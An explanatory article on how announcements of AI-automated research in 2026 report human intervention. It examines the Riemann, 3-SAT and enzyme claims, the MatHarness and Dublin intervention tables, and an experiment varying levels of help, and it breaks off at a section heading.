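# Reporting human intervention in claims of automated research

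## What does it mean to say an AI did the research on its own?

Automated research is scientific or mathematical work in which an AI system does steps that researchers used to do themselves, such as reading the literature, proposing ideas, writing and running code, and drafting the paper. In 2026 companies and university groups announced results of this kind in mathematics, computer science, physics and biology. Several of the announcements included an autonomy claim, which is a statement that an AI system produced a result with no human help, or with help of a stated and limited kind. Readers rely on these claims to judge how capable the system is and who deserves the credit. The claims are harder to interpret than they look, because a person can change the outcome of a research project at many points.

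The system is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A model by itself can only reply. To do research, it needs a harness, which is the human-written software, prompts and rules that turn it into a research agent. A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of a research project by itself, using tools such as search, code and computing clusters. The harness sends the model a task, and the model's reply may include a request, such as to run a program. The harness runs the program, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This loop continues until the model returns a final answer or reaches a limit that the harness's developers set. A run is one attempt, from starting instructions to final output, and its transcript is the full text of the prompts,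 model outputs and tool calls. A harness can also start many copies of a model at once and let one assign work to the others, which developers call subagents.

Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, uses nearly the same term for tools that can perform research independently. Pennock argues that these tools cannot be authors because they cannot bear moral responsibility for their contributions, and that the scientists who use them must oversee them, accurately disclose what the tools did, and answer for the work. Scientists can make that disclosure only if they can tell which parts of the work the agent did and which a person did.

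### Where people enter a project

A good worked example is Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an August post in which the company that makes the Claude models described one project in unusual detail. It concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the points at which a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that determine the distribution of the prime numbers lie on a single line. Claude did not prove it, but raised the share of zeros that mathematicians could prove to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. (A proof of the whole hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.)

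Somebody has to choose the question, and some questions are much more fully worked out than others. Here Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematics to it. That request gave the model almost no direction, and the result concerned a neighbouring problem that Sumner had not set. By contrast, von Hippel (2026), in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, described challenging AI companies to do a calculation in theoretical physics that specialists knew how to do in principle but that seemed too demanding to carry out. Claude met the challenge about a month later. Von Hippel, a former physicist in that subfield, had already done an easily overlooked part of the research by finding a problem that was hard, well defined and worth solving.

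People also write the harness before any run begins. Sumner used Claude Code, Anthropic's general tool for programming. A more specialised harness may contain advice about the subject, such as which databases to search, what an interesting result looks like, and when to abandon an idea. This advice shapes every run, even if nobody intervenes while the agent works.

People can give hints after a run has started. Claude first generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 shell commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, along the lines of "keep going", and contained no mathematics. But Anthropic thought they had helped the model get past its initial scepticism about making progress. If Sumner had stopped after the 650 failures, there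 would have been nothing to publish. Whether such messages count as help depends on whether help means contributing ideas or affecting the outcome.

Approvals matter more in some fields than in others. An agent working on a proof may need no permission, but a laboratory experiment costs money and someone has to decide to run it. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search. In the latter two, a computer can verify a candidate solution at negligible cost, so a system can generate and score large numbers of them. Biomedical tests are slow, costly and only partly informative, and Zitnik envisages scientists still choosing which experiments to pursue. Anyone claiming autonomy in biology therefore has more human decisions to account for than someone claiming it in mathematics, even if the two agents are equally able.

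After the runs, somebody has to decide which outputs are worth keeping. In the zeta project, much of this selection happened inside the system. By Anthropic's count, two of the 60 subagents developed the key ideas, 13 fed ideas to those two, 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments and two helped to write the paper. People also select between projects. If a company gives its model fifty open problems and writes a post about the one it solved, no transcript of the successful run would show that choice. The August post does not give the number of other problems, if any, that staff tried in the same way.

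People then check the work and may rewrite it. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the zeta result, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. A third employee worked with Claude on a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Claude drafted the paper, and the company's mathematicians wrote a shorter note for specialists. A checker who finds a gap and reports it to the agent has given it a hint, so checking can become part of the research.

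### Two claims in computer science

The August post is long and rather chatty, but most autonomy claims are only a sentence or two long, and the reader has to work out which of these stages they cover.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI both announced that internal models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about a problem called 3-SAT. The task is to determine whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) introduces this kind of question for general readers. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps, about 10³⁰ for a hundred variables. Better methods had reduced the exponent to a smaller multiple of *n*, and the hypothesis was that no method could reduce it below some fixed multiple of *n*. Anthropic's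 *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*, so the hypothesis is false.

Apart from a note on OpenAI's parallel work, the paper's provenance statement has two sentences. According to the first, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and "no human input". According to the second, researchers worked with Claude to improve the presentation. This is more precise than most such statements because it gives a date and a token count and separates finding the algorithm from writing it up. But some text must have started the run, and a reader cannot tell whether it contained only the problem or also a page of suggestions about promising methods. A reader also cannot tell who picked 3-SAT, whether the 14 million tokens include failed attempts, or how much of the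 argument lies outside the "core algorithm".

Anthropic was more explicit about checking. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the paper as stating that AI models wrote the Lean proof and that other instances of the same models reviewed it. AI models also compared the Lean version with the printed one. This doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, because Lean has checked the proof, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in an October 2026 post, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, that researchers had published simpler proofs within days. But the soundness of a proof is not evidence of who found it, since a proof that a person dictated line by line would also pass Lean.

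Short claims also change when others repeat them. In *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 changed "no human input" to "zero human intervention" and made Claude the paper's only author. The change in wording matters because input is what goes into a run, whereas an intervention is any human act that changes what the agent does or what people publish from its work. Anthropic reports one such act in the second sentence of its own statement.

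The other claim comes from a university-style paper that three human authors, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, posted on November 23, 2026. It presents an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, given the cost of each possible link. The algorithm is deterministic, meaning that it makes no random choices, and its running time is proportional to the number of links. A randomised algorithm that fast has existed since 1995. The best running time proven for a deterministic algorithm had been longer by a factor that grows extremely slowly with the size of the network, and closing this last gap had been an open problem for decades.

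Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, quoted the authors' account of their method in a blog post that month, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. This is a modest statement for academics to make about their own paper, and it identifies the human work at the end of the project. But they gave no figure for "minimal", and readers have to guess what they counted as "intellectual". The word presumably excludes messages such as "keep going", and perhaps also the decision to run the model again after a poor answer. Three specialists in algorithms can also recognise a promising idea among many bad ones, which is a real contribution even when they add nothing to the idea itself.

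### The dispute over Anthropic's biology finding

The most contested claim of autumn 2026 was in biology. On September 23, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a new life sciences group and its first result. The company wrote that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it a "Claude-led discovery".

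According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They first collected over 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. From these they chose 3,500 candidate systems, and they wrote reports for human readers on 20 of them. The announcement centred on one system, which Anthropic named ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and has three parts: a reverse transcriptase that earlier studies had identified, a partner gene, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, each about 200 nucleotides (letters of the genetic code) long. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system from which biologists made their best-known gene-editing tool. In the laboratory, the repeats produced distinct short RNA molecules when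 such a virus infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria, so they evidently do something. Nobody knows what they do, and nobody has shown that ART edits genes.

Anthropic said it contributed the initial prompt and the later laboratory work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company as saying that human scientists perform all of the lab work. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it aimed for a kind of biology "in which agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process". That aim is hard to reconcile with "autonomously" unless the word refers only to the 21 hours of searching, which is probably what the company meant.

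The objections began within days. Some biologists thought the finding was too slight to call a discovery. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a viral post in which a biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly later endorsed the post. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results were preliminary and did not give a full picture of the mechanism. But Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, found the work "genuinely intriguing", and Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought it was a real change that an agent had taken a broad direction and judged for itself what mattered in the data.

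Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the finding was not new. Mestre's team had studied the same enzymes for four years, and Mestre had kept unpublished dissertation drafts and analyses of them on a private Claude account. "It is essentially the same finding," Mestre told CNN. At first Mestre wondered aloud whether Anthropic's team had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denied it, but Mestre still announced an end to all use of Claude. By October, according to Recul, Mestre had narrowed the argument. Mestre said there was no way to show that Anthropic had taken the work, and did not accuse the company of doing so deliberately, but thought it more plausible that the search had relied on a good deal of prior knowledge and human direction than that the agents had worked autonomously. Anthropic did not answer CNN's request for comment.

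Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that systems like this "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". Anthropic's preprint has six authors, four of whom are senior molecular biologists.

A good record of interventions would have settled part of this quarrel. In the preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that they chose reverse transcriptases as the test case, so people picked the enzyme family and the agents searched within it. How much of the finding belongs to the agents also depends on the exact text of the prompt. If it told them to look for repeats beside the enzyme, a person had supplied half the finding. The agents' share was much larger if the prompt asked only for anything unusual. Yoon and colleagues report that session transcripts show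 Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats as atypical. This supports the claim that the model noticed the pattern, but the evidence comes from the people making the claim, and a reader would also want to see the instructions.

It is similarly unclear how much of the filtering people did. The agents reduced 3,500 candidates to 20, or about 0.6%. Yoon and colleagues place ART "among the top candidates", and somebody then chose it for laboratory tests and for the announcement. If senior biologists read 20 reports and saw that one was exciting, Finkelstein's description is fair for that step. A short, dated list of who discarded which candidates would answer this question. It would show less about the expertise built into the harness beforehand, which readers could judge only by seeing the harness.

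The evidence needed to check Mestre's suspicion about the private chats depends on how the material would have reached the model. A complete transcript would contain the material if someone had put it into the prompt or an agent had retrieved it during the search. If it had entered the model earlier, through training, an investigator could not find this in any record of the 21 hours and would need records of the training data.

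No such record can settle the remaining objections. Finding out whether Mestre saw the pattern first would require comparing the preprint with unpublished drafts in Copenhagen, which no outsider has been able to do. Anthropic's agents could have worked without any help and still have come second. Only further experiments can show what ART does, and therefore whether it matters. Much of the public argument mixed these questions, so doubts about ART's importance sounded like doubts about the agents' autonomy.

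### Checkable and comparable

A report of human intervention can fail two separate tests. It is checkable if an outsider can find out whether it is true, and it is comparable with another paper's report if the same words or numbers mean the same thing in both.

The 3-SAT paper illustrates the first test because it contains one claim of each sort. Anyone with a computer can run the Lean proof. The claim of "no human input" concerns what happened inside Anthropic on and before October 16. To check it, an outsider would need the transcript and some reason to believe that it is complete and comes from the only run that mattered. The claim may well be true, but it rests on Anthropic's word.

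Sumner's messages of encouragement would be reported differently under each of the three autumn wordings. They are plainly human input, so the zeta project could not have claimed to have had none if it had received them. They are hardly intellectual, so they might not count at all by the standard of the spanning tree paper. They also give so little direction that they barely fit the phrase "high-level direction". A reader who ranked the three autumn results by autonomy based on their wording would therefore mostly be comparing word choices, not levels of autonomy.

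A count of human interventions can pass one test and fail the other. Two companies could use the same definition and each report three interventions, which would make their counts comparable, but nobody else could check them if the logs were private. A university group could publish every transcript but count a full day of coaching as a single intervention. Readers could verify that count but couldn't meaningfully compare it with one from another paper.

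## What counts as a human intervention, and what does a count show?

The definition of an intervention covers every message that has an effect but gives no unit for counting, so a group could report a day of coaching as one intervention or as fifty. Any group that publishes a total has therefore chosen a counting rule, whether or not it states the rule in its paper. The choice of rule can change the total for the same work from zero to several dozen.

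### Choices behind a total

Every run starts from something a person wrote, and groups differ on whether to count it. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports five runs in which a general-purpose coding agent chose its own question, did the study on a laptop and wrote the paper. The records list every later input by type. The agent received a critique it had requested from another model, an AI-written review passed on word for word, and fixed messages telling it to resume after it had reached a usage limit. People gave it no research advice after the start, so a count that begins there comes to zero.

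But the instruction document was about 7,300 words long, with another 2,400 words on how to choose a question. Fujimura had revised these instructions over 13 development runs, and small changes in them coincided with large changes of subject. The instructions for the tenth run set the field as computer science. Nine of the agent's 15 candidate questions concerned computer systems, and none concerned a problem in society. For the eleventh run, Fujimura removed the field and added a hint about using open data to discover societal problems or help solve them. The same model then wrote 14 of its 15 candidates about such problems, and it chose to study chemical pollution in drinking water, where the tenth run had studied software caches. Fujimura points out that other instructions changed at the same time, so the hint may not explain the whole shift.

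Even so, it would be odd to call the subject of the later studies the agent's own choice without mentioning the hint. Counting the brief as one intervention barely helps, because that adds one to every project's count and doesn't distinguish a ten-word brief from a 7,300-word one. Readers need to see the text of the brief and know about earlier attempts. Someone who reads a disappointing result, rewrites the brief and starts again has steered the research by any ordinary standard, but a record of the final run alone won't show this. Fujimura avoids this problem by publishing a table of all 13 development runs.

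Approvals raise a different problem because their number depends on how often the harness asks for them. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent for a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses experiments and machines carry them out. A person approves each campaign once, including its objective, method, candidate samples and budget. The agent may then submit samples, analyse the results, repeat failed measurements and close the campaign without asking again. A laboratory whose more cautious staff wanted to approve every sample would log dozens of approvals for the same work, even if its agent were just as capable.

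A count of approvals also doesn't show how much a person influenced the work. If a person accepted all nine plans that an agent proposed, the agent would probably have done much the same work without the checkpoints. If the person accepted nine plans and sent back twenty, the checkpoints shaped the project. Both cases count as nine approvals, so a useful record has to include the refusals.

A person's silence can mean rejection or consent, depending on what happens if nobody answers. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes a plant operator who deliberately ignores an AI system's warning that a pump needs replacing, and classes this as an intervention because the operator has rejected the system's conclusion. If the system instead ordered a new pump automatically unless somebody objected, the same silence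 would be consent, and hardly anyone would log it. The self-driving laboratory has a switch that lets the agent act, and a person can turn the switch off at any moment. Leaving it on for a week is also a decision, at least if somebody is watching. The simplest remedy is to record who looked at what, even when they did nothing.

Long messages are harder to count because one message can contain several changes. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) lists nine interventions in a project at University College Dublin. One demands bolder hypotheses, requires a novelty check for each idea and provides a menu of research directions. Another gives the agent access to the literature, requires it to cite what it finds and permits it to change code. Counting each change separately gives about 16 interventions, though another reader might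 reasonably count 14 or 20.

People can also store corrections in the harness, which is the last complication and the most important one when comparing a new system with a mature one. A person who corrects an agent's mistake can tell the agent once or write the correction into the rules that govern every later run. Herrmann uses "intervention" only for a temporary change, after which the automated process resumes as before, and calls a lasting change a reconfiguration. Under that definition, a group could turn most of its interventions into reconfigurations and report a falling count, even though its people had supplied just as much knowledge.

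### Seven categories and sixteen interventions

The fullest worked scheme is in *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the company Prentis AI. The paper describes a harness for computational materials science and one project carried out with it, on copper-zinc alloys, which industry uses as catalysts for making methanol. The agent used simulations to determine whether the molecules that stick to the metal during the reaction draw zinc atoms to the surface or drive them below it. The simulations mainly used density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method for calculating the energy of an arrangement of atoms.

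Over roughly two weeks, the system made 13,679 tool calls and used about 970 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). Fei and colleagues sort human interventions into seven categories and report 16 interventions in this project.

| Category | What the person does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Initial specification | Sets the question, scope, constraints or computing resources | 1 |
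| Domain clarification | Supplies missing scientific information or an interpretation | 0 |
| Local correction | Corrects a simulation set-up, software configuration or analysis | 3 |
| Goal steering | Reorders, refines or redefines the research goal | 2 |
| Method constraint | Requires or forbids a method, model or computational route | 1 |
| Auditor escalation | Resolves an uncertainty or conflict that the system cannot justify resolving alone | 9, including approvals |
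| Termination decision | Stops or redirects the project | 0 |

This is much better than a bare total. Fei and colleagues describe each of the 16 acts and print the starting objective in full. They also designed the harness so that people could not edit the project's files or steer the agent off the record, although a reader has to trust that the team kept to this. (Logs that outsiders can test for tampering are a separate subject.)

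The categories still leave much to judgement. None of them covers an ordinary approval, so all nine approvals share a row with escalations, where an AI auditor passes a problem to a person. Some of the nine resolve a scientific problem. In one, a person confirmed that the agent should stop relying on a quick approximate model after the DFT calculations had contradicted it. Others are decisions about resources or scope, such as extending the study from copper-rich to zinc-rich alloys. The first approval includes two decisions, since a person chose which of the AI-written proposals to pursue and then approved the plan for carrying it out. Choosing the proposal determined the paper's topic, so it was arguably the largest human contribution after the starting objective.

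It is also unclear who thought of some of the changes. The thesis was widened from the effect of the molecules alone to the joint effect of the molecules and the shape of the crystal surface. Fei and colleagues list this as human goal steering, but in their narrative of the project they describe what appears to be the same change as the system's own revision of its goal in response to evidence. They also count the repair of a software fault as a human correction in the intervention table, whereas in the narrative they write that MatHarness traced the cause and then refer to "a one-time human diagnosis". Perhaps the agent traced the cause and a person recognised the general lesson. A separate column for who proposed each change, beside the one for who approved it, would have made this clear.

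Four of the 16 interventions became stored instructions, which Fei and colleagues call skills. These were the three local corrections and the method constraint. The problems did not come back during the project, and Fei and colleagues argue that such interventions belong in a different total. They write

H = H_cap + H_run,

where H is the number of human interventions, H_cap is the number that permanently improve the system, and H_run is the number that every new project will need again. Here H_cap is 4 and H_run is 12. Over many projects the cost of the four corrections, spread across all of them, shrinks towards zero, so Fei and colleagues consider H_run the authentic measure of continuing autonomy.

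This is sensible for estimating labour costs, but it works less well for deciding who did the science, as one of the four corrections shows. A person set a rule that the system should discard any comparison in which a molecule appeared to shift the energy by more than 0.5 electronvolts, because a shift that large suggested that the simulated surface had rearranged itself. The rule removed eight of the 25 comparisons. The main finding, that most of the molecules drive zinc below the surface in copper-rich alloys, rests on 14 of the remaining 17. If MatHarness applies the rule to another alloy, a human judgement will again determine which data are kept, but H_run will not include it. A paper about that later project should list the stored human rules that the run used, even though nobody intervened to apply them. Fei and colleagues report only one project, so there is no evidence yet of how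 many new corrections a second would need.

### Nine interventions in ten weeks

Safdar and Saadeldin gave a single language-model agent the whole job of improving an image-recognition network. They required the network to compare its feature channels with one another, whereas standard designs of this type compare positions in the image. The agent therefore could not simply copy published recipes. The agent proposed one change at a time, trained the network, and kept the change if accuracy improved. It ran roughly 100 experiments in about ten weeks, using some 2,400 GPU-hours.

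On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. The agent's first change produced about four-fifths of the gain. On the much larger ImageNet-1K collection, accuracy rose only from 77.65% to 77.91% after 18 attempts.

The nine interventions begin with the research brief and end with the team's decision to stop. In between, people told the agent not to keep checking the job queue, gave it access to the literature, and moved it to a larger network and harder images. They also pushed it towards structural changes when progress stalled, improved its use of its own notes, set new rules about novelty, and switched the main test to ImageNet-1K. Safdar and Saadeldin present this as a complete record, describe every entry as strategic, and say the agent made all tactical decisions.

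An appendix to the same paper describes other human interventions. The agent twice tried to train a network on a computer meant only for logging in, and a script now blocks such attempts. Another script simplifies the scheduler's messages, because the agent had mistaken waiting jobs for running ones. Neither script is counted among the nine interventions. The team also spent one to two hours a day during active phases watching for failures and "unblocking when they occurred", but the table has no separate entries for that unblocking. Safdar and Saadeldin disclose these omissions, which are understandable, but a reader who saw only the table would underestimate how much attention the agent needed.

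The entries also vary widely in importance. Telling the agent to end its turn after submitting a job saved tokens but added nothing to the research. Before the final phase, the team gave the agent a menu of five structural ideas, including low-rank factorisation, which approximates a large calculation with a smaller one. The team meant the menu as inspiration and told the agent to find new ideas in the literature, but the agent's 18 hypotheses in that phase included adaptations of all five. Its best result on ImageNet-1K came from a low-rank method adapted from a published paper. Safdar and Saadeldin call the menu a direction-shaping intervention, but it adds as much to the total as the instruction about job submission.

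The research brief already mentioned several of these ideas, but Safdar and Saadeldin found that the agent tended to work near its latest success and did not take them up on its own. Some became part of the project only after people explicitly prompted the agent. The influence of a suggestion therefore depended on when and how forcefully people made it. A reader could not have learned this from the number of entries, or even from a list of the ideas in the brief.

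Access to the literature may have mattered more. Before the agent had it, 2 of its 42 hypotheses changed the network's code and the rest changed only its settings. Afterwards, 16 of 21 changed the code. But the same intervention also gave the agent permission to change the code and asked it for new mechanisms, and Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects. Bundling several changes into one entry therefore makes the count ambiguous and makes it harder to learn what each change did.

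### Dividing the work by the interventions

With two itemised records, it is natural to calculate how much work each system did per intervention.

| | Dublin agent | MatHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Listed interventions | 9 | 16 |
| Approximate duration | 10 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Approximate GPU-hours | 2,400 | 970 |
| GPU-hours per intervention | 267 | 61 |
| GPU-hours per intervention, leaving out starting briefs, approvals and the closing decision | 343 | 162 |
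| Interventions per week | 0.9 | 8 |
| Experiments or DFT runs per intervention | 11 | 12 |

The third calculation divides by seven interventions for Dublin and six for MatHarness. The last row uses Dublin's roughly 100 experiments and all 191 of MatHarness's DFT runs, including tests and restarts.

Measured by GPU-hours per intervention, the Dublin agent looks more than four times as independent as MatHarness. The ratio falls to about two if both intervention totals exclude briefs, approvals and the decision to stop. The Dublin agent looks nearly nine times as independent when measured by weeks per intervention, but has no lead when measured by experiments per intervention. MatHarness also made about 855 tool calls per intervention, and the Dublin paper has no equivalent figure.

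None of these ratios measures autonomy. GPU-hours measure how much computation the experiments used. The Dublin agent ended its turn whenever it submitted a job, and one job ran for about six days while the agent did nothing. Training each network for twice as long would have roughly doubled the GPU-hours per intervention without any more decisions by the agent. Weeks have the same problem, since about 90% of the Dublin project's time went on training or waiting in a queue. What counts as an experiment also differs between projects. In Dublin it was a new idea about the design of a network, while in the MatHarness project it was often one of many similar calculations in an approved plan.

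The harnesses also had different approval procedures. MatHarness stops at important decisions and requests approval, and these approvals make up over half of its interventions. The Dublin agent had no such checkpoints within each phase, so no approvals were recorded there. Removing MatHarness's nine approvals doesn't make the records equivalent, because the Dublin agent made some of the corresponding decisions alone and its human team made others between phases.

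A low count can even be a sign of poor supervision. In its first phase, the Dublin agent tested 29 consecutive hypotheses involving small adjustments. Six succeeded, with an average gain of 0.17 percentage points. Safdar and Saadeldin say that the agent did not recognise on its own that it had exhausted this approach, and it moved on only after people changed its tools and instructions. If somebody had stepped in after ten hypotheses, the project might well have gone faster, and the count would have been no lower. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about robots in *Physical AI*, a survey of that field. Fewer interventions may reduce costs, but withholding help that a robot needs can make it fail at the task or act unsafely.

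Each record describes a single attempt by one system, and the two systems worked on different problems. The two ratios would mean more if the teams had given both systems the same problem, under the same rules for asking for help, and had repeated the runs.

### An experiment with seven levels of help

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, May 2026) came closer to such a test by holding the system fixed and varying the help it received. The system divides a project into 23 stages, from choosing a topic to checking the citations. It was run on ten topics, mostly small machine-learning studies, in seven modes that differed in which stages received guidance. Scripts standing in for an expert supplied the guidance, and each mode received the same material at any stage it covered. Every finished paper received a quality score from 1 to 10, with 5 or more counting as an acceptance.

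| Mode | Stages with guidance | Interventions | Valid papers out of 10 | Mean quality | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final check | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Result analysis, draft, final check | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
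| CoPilot | All six stages in the two rows above | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues report acceptance as a share of valid papers, which is 87.5% for CoPilot. This measure can favor modes that fail to finish, so the last column converts the shares to numbers of papers, and CoPilot still comes first.

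More help did not mean better papers. Three modes had three interventions each but produced different patterns of success. Early guidance made the experiments feasible. On one topic, it reduced a design with 240 combinations of conditions to 60, few enough for the system to run. Late guidance kept the conclusions within what the evidence supported, but it was useless if the experiments had produced no evidence. Most of the invalid runs failed at the drafting stage, because the harness does not write a paper without usable results.

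A well-placed remark improved the paper on one topic, methods for choosing between statistical models with little data. Without help, the system got the same result for all eight methods it compared, an estimated bias of exactly zero, and wrote the paper anyway. The automatic check for invented figures passed the numbers because they were real measurements. In CoPilot mode, the guidance was to check that the methods gave different outcomes, and the resulting paper contained a comparison worth reading. It scored 8 instead of 4, but both scores came from the harness's own quality check, which was also one of the stages at which CoPilot received guidance.

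The poor result for Step-by-Step is harder to interpret. Step-by-Step covered every stage that CoPilot covered, with the same material, and most of its additional interventions were simple approvals, yet its papers scored about two points lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that approvals at unimportant stages add noise. They may be right, but the comparison used only ten topics and single runs, which vary a great deal. In a separate test on the same topics, they ran the fully automatic mode three times and kept the best paper. The mean score rose from 4.03 to 5.62, a bigger improvement than Step-by-Step achieved over a single automatic run. This increase mainly shows how much luck affects a single run, though choosing the best of several outputs is also a human contribution if a person does it.

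The experiment therefore reasonably supports the idea that the timing and content of help matter more than the amount, but only weakly supports the idea that excessive approval does harm. It provides little evidence about how a live expert would behave, because a script cannot notice something odd in a result and ask about it. The system also ran on GPT-5.3-codex, an older OpenAI model than those in Fujimura's October runs, and a newer model might need help at different points.

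The counts are uncertain even in this controlled setting, where the researchers designed and scripted the interventions in advance. The paper's main table gives 6 interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while the text gives 19 and 29. CoPilot could also pause for guidance when the system was unsure, which may explain part of the difference, but the gap for Step-by-Step is harder to explain because that mode already covered every stage.

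### Hours, unassisted stretches and ideas

Person-hours avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on how many messages the coaching took, and they include time spent silently watching. The Dublin team estimated one to two hours a day. If the active phases filled all ten weeks, at five working days a week, that comes to 50 to 100 hours, or roughly 6 to 11 hours for each listed intervention. Fei and colleagues give no comparable figure for MatHarness. They estimate that an experienced doctoral student would need one to two months for a similar project, but this covers the labour that the system replaced and doesn't show how long people spent supervising it.

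Hours are a good measure of human effort but a poor measure of intellectual contribution. A specialist may have set the 0.5-electronvolt rule in a few minutes, and it removed almost a third of the comparisons. Someone who watches a training job all afternoon may contribute nothing. It is also unclear how to count the months people spend building a harness, which could exceed all the time they spend on any one project.

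Another approach is to report how long a system works without help. Researchers proposed this for self-driving laboratories before today's research agents existed. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, recommend reporting how long a laboratory has run and how long it could run in theory, each with and without human assistance. In one of their studies, a reactor could run for a month without stopping for cleaning, but one of its chemicals spoiled within two days and somebody had to make a fresh supply. They report a demonstrated unassisted lifetime of two days and an assisted lifetime of up to one month.

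The two figures are more informative together than either is alone, especially when reported with the reason for the interruption. A reader can then see that the reactor needs a routine delivery, which a more stable chemical would make unnecessary. If a research agent stopped every two days because it had lost track of the question, the same figures would indicate a much more serious weakness.

For research agents, though, the longest unassisted stretch is easy to misread. Fujimura's instructions allowed 12 hours to produce a draft, so no run could show whether the agent could work usefully for a week. The Dublin agent could run much longer, and it made a long series of mostly fruitless adjustments with no listed intervention for research reasons. That stretch was the most impressive in the record by number of hypotheses, but one of the least productive. A stretch is worth reporting only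 together with what the agent achieved in it. Calculating its length also requires an intervention log, a dated record of every intervention with its kind and content. The published Dublin and MatHarness tables list interventions by phase or stage, without dates.

A third option is to count only the interventions in which a person supplied a scientific idea. This is closest to what readers usually want to know when a company says that its AI made a discovery. Setting aside the starting briefs, the Dublin team clearly supplied ideas with its menu of five directions. Its advice to re-tune the training settings for a larger network was a more modest idea, and its push towards structural changes is a borderline case. In the MatHarness project, the rule for discarding data qualifies, as do the wider thesis and the extension to zinc-rich alloys if people thought of them first. The totals of nine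 and sixteen interventions then fall to perhaps two or three in each project.

That similarity is tentative, because another reader could classify several of the entries differently. Two people could classify them independently and report how often they disagreed, which would at least show how much the classification depends on judgement. They would need the wording of each intervention and what the agent had proposed just before it. For example, a person who says "try the low-rank version" has supplied an idea if the agent had never mentioned that version, but has only approved a suggestion if the agent had just listed it.

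This classification also cannot replace the other measures. Jarred Sumner's encouragement in the zeta project would not count as an idea, although it helped to keep the model going. Somebody deciding whether to leave an agent alone for a week needs to know about such messages, even though they matter little in deciding who deserves credit for the theorem.

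## How should selection among many outputs be reported?

Choosing which outputs to publish is an intervention, even if nobody changes a word of the paper, because it determines what readers see. Most of the counts discussed so far would miss it. A person can run an agent twenty times and publish only the best output without sending a message, correcting a mistake or supplying an idea. The simplest way to report this choice is a selection ratio, which is the number of outputs that people kept or published divided by the number that the system produced or attempted. In this example, the ratio is 1 in 20.

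Readers need the ratio because they tend to treat a published result as typical of the system that produced it, which can be misleading. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) scored AI-generated research ideas by how closely they matched the decisions in human papers. The mean score was 0.15 for all the ideas, but 0.29 for just the best idea for each paper. The system was the same in both cases, and the higher figure depends on having the human paper to identify the best idea.

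### The arithmetic of repeated tries

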